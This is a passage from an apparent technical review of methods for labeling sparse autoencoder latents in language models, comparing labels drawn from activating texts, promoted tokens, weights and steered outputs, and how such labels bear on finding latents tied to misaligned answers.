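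Guo and colleagues tested a similar gradient-based estimate on four model-SAE pairs. Among latents whose removal had any effect, the estimate correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear fit between activations and outputs was right in only 17% to 35%. The fit used only the final token, so it predicted no change for latents active only earlier in the prompt, which probably explains part of its poor result.

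In one example, Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked first by statistical association with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Tasks like this have a short known answer, so the estimate may be less accurate for misalignment, which can develop over a whole paragraph.

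Attribution doesn't use labels, so selecting latents by attribution avoids favoring those with harshly worded labels. But the selected latents still need descriptions.

### Labels written from outputs

An explainer can write a label from a latent's effects on the model's output instead of the texts that activate it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested two versions of this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One gives the explainer the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest. The other raises the latent's activation on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

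Each label was tested by steering a model with its latent and with two random latents, producing three sets of text. A judge, GPT-4o mini, chose the set that best matched the label. For latents in the main activations of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels written from activating texts, 57% with logit-lens labels and 55% with token-change labels. Guessing would give 33%. Labels from activating texts were usually better for predicting what activates the latent, and combining the kinds of evidence generally worked best.

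Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared text-based and logit-lens labels for 100 latents. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the logit-lens label was a broader version of the text-based one, and for another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had labels with no clear connection. All these labels had passed tests of both activity and effect, so less reliable labels might disagree more often.

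A latent from the same study shows how the choice of evidence can change a label's tone. It is active mainly on text about business and competition and promotes the idea of war, which suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer given only the promoted tokens might produce the label "violent conflict", which would sound alarming on a list of safety-related latents.

The logit-lens explainer's input also includes the tokens that a latent suppresses, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish promoted from suppressed concepts. This may only make the label vague when the subject is ordinary, but it could reverse the meaning when the subject is evaluative. A latent that makes insults less likely could get the label "insults", and a safety team might then remove it even though it helps keep the model's outputs civil.

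One of Vetter and colleagues' labels seems to take its tone from the tokens the latent promotes. GPT-5 described the texts that activate Gemma 3 latent 11668 as general statements framed by common function words, and described the promoted tokens, which include "immoral", "slavery" and "humiliation", as indicating taboo topics. The short title, "Taboo Content Framing", mentions the taboo content but not the function words. It may suit the latent's effect, since steering with the latent produced up to 8.75% misaligned answers, but it poorly describes the text that activates the latent.

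Lists of the tokens a latent promotes are sometimes useless for labeling it. Gemma 2's "Prescriptive Gender Morality" latent has a best rate of 35%, but the tokens it promotes include "MLLoader", "InputBorder" and "createCell". An explainer working from that list would probably label it a programming latent.

### Labels written from weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a latent's direction with the model's vectors for output tokens, as the logit lens does, to list the tokens the latent promotes. They also compare the weights that activate the latent with the vectors for input tokens, to list the tokens likely to activate it. Their method uses neither a text corpus nor an explainer.

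Liu and Deng count a latent as meaningful if the ten tokens at the top of a list have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if the scores concentrate on a few tokens. For promoted tokens, about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which they set at the median for one layer. Fewer latents passed in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, so the method is least informative where researchers usually look for misalignment.

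Researchers checked the results by removing meaningful latents from Gemma 2 9B and Llama and measuring the change in the score of each latent's top token. The change was larger than for a comparison latent in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

Labels taken directly from lists of promoted tokens, without an explainer, avoid an explainer's stock phrases about harm, but they can still pick up evaluative words from the lists. One Gemma latent promotes "positive", "favorable", "triumphant" and "prosperous", so a positive label would be fair. Another promotes "trusted" and "Trust" along with "distrust" and "mistrust". These tokens support both the reassuring label "trust" and the worrying label "distrust", so "whether to trust someone" would be more accurate than either.

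*SAEVerbalizer* describes a model that writes a label for a latent after researchers add the latent's direction to the model's activations. The model isn't given the texts that activate the latent, but it was trained on labels that explainers wrote from such texts. If those labels were too harsh, the model could learn to write overly harsh labels too. The evaluation wouldn't reveal this, because it measures agreement with other labels from the same source. The best version agreed with 56% of the labels in a strictly filtered random sample.

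### When a judge reads the steered text

Steered answers are richer evidence than a list of tokens, but someone has to interpret them. If a language model interprets them, its habitual wording can reintroduce evaluative words that the other methods kept out of labels. For example, "provocative" in the name of OpenAI's latent came from GPT-5's description of steered answers.

Steering strength can also affect a label's wording. Researchers often use the highest strength that keeps answers coherent, because it gives the clearest effect. A latent for emphatic language might produce "You really should save more" at a low strength and "Only a fool would fail to save!" at a high one. A judge that reads only the second answer could reasonably label the latent "contemptuous advice".

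Sometimes stronger steering changes the kind of text as well as its intensity. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is active when the model's output states that it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such disclaimers. At one positive strength, the answers often read like those of a contemplative philosopher instead, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. When they steered against a disclaimer latent in Gemma, the model's output used a collective "we".

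The change was clean in Gemma, but only a minority of the Qwen answers were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked the 50 highest-ranked Qwen latents and found no other coherent switches, partly because strong steering had already damaged the text. These cases show that a label written from answers at one steering strength can be wrong at another, but not how often this happens.

Labels that add an unnecessary judgment can also pass the matching test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. Suppose steering with an "emphatic language" latent produces heated answers, while steering with the two random latents produces calm ones. The judge would probably pick the heated set for both "emphatic language" and "hostile language", so both labels would pass. Replacing one calm set with emphatic praise and the other with politely worded hostility would help distinguish the two labels.

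A judge's description of steered answers would be more trustworthy if the judge didn't know the latent's existing label or the study's purpose. The judge should also see unsteered answers to the same questions and answers steered at several strengths. The comparison of neutral and safety-focused prompts proposed earlier for explainers would work for judges too.

### Interpretability scores and steering usefulness

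If labels explained latents' effects well, SAEs with more accurate labels should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs trained on three open models. They gave each SAE an interpretability score for how well a judge could use the labels to predict the latents' activity, and a steering score for how well the steered text expressed the labelled concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

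The interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest in the SAEs with the fewest active latents per token and absent or slightly negative in those with the most.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, a measure that doesn't use labels. This raised the average steering score in all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability score and the percentage improvement in its steering score was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

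They interpret this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness. But an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so correlation with improvement isn't the same as correlation with the final score. The figure is only weak evidence that interpretability stops mattering once researchers have chosen effective latents.

The steering score also depends on the labels. If a latent labelled "cake" reliably makes the model write about weddings, the latent gets a low score for expressing the concept, even though its effect is strong. Some of the correlation could therefore come from good labels raising both scores.

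These results come from comparing whole SAEs, so they can't show whether a particular label predicts its latent's effect. Paulo and colleagues did compare individual latents, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a negative correlation between several activity-based scores and an intervention-based score. For misalignment, the 126 latents that Vetter and colleagues chose would allow a more direct test. Researchers could score each label on held-out texts and check whether the 25 effective latents have more accurate labels than the other 101.
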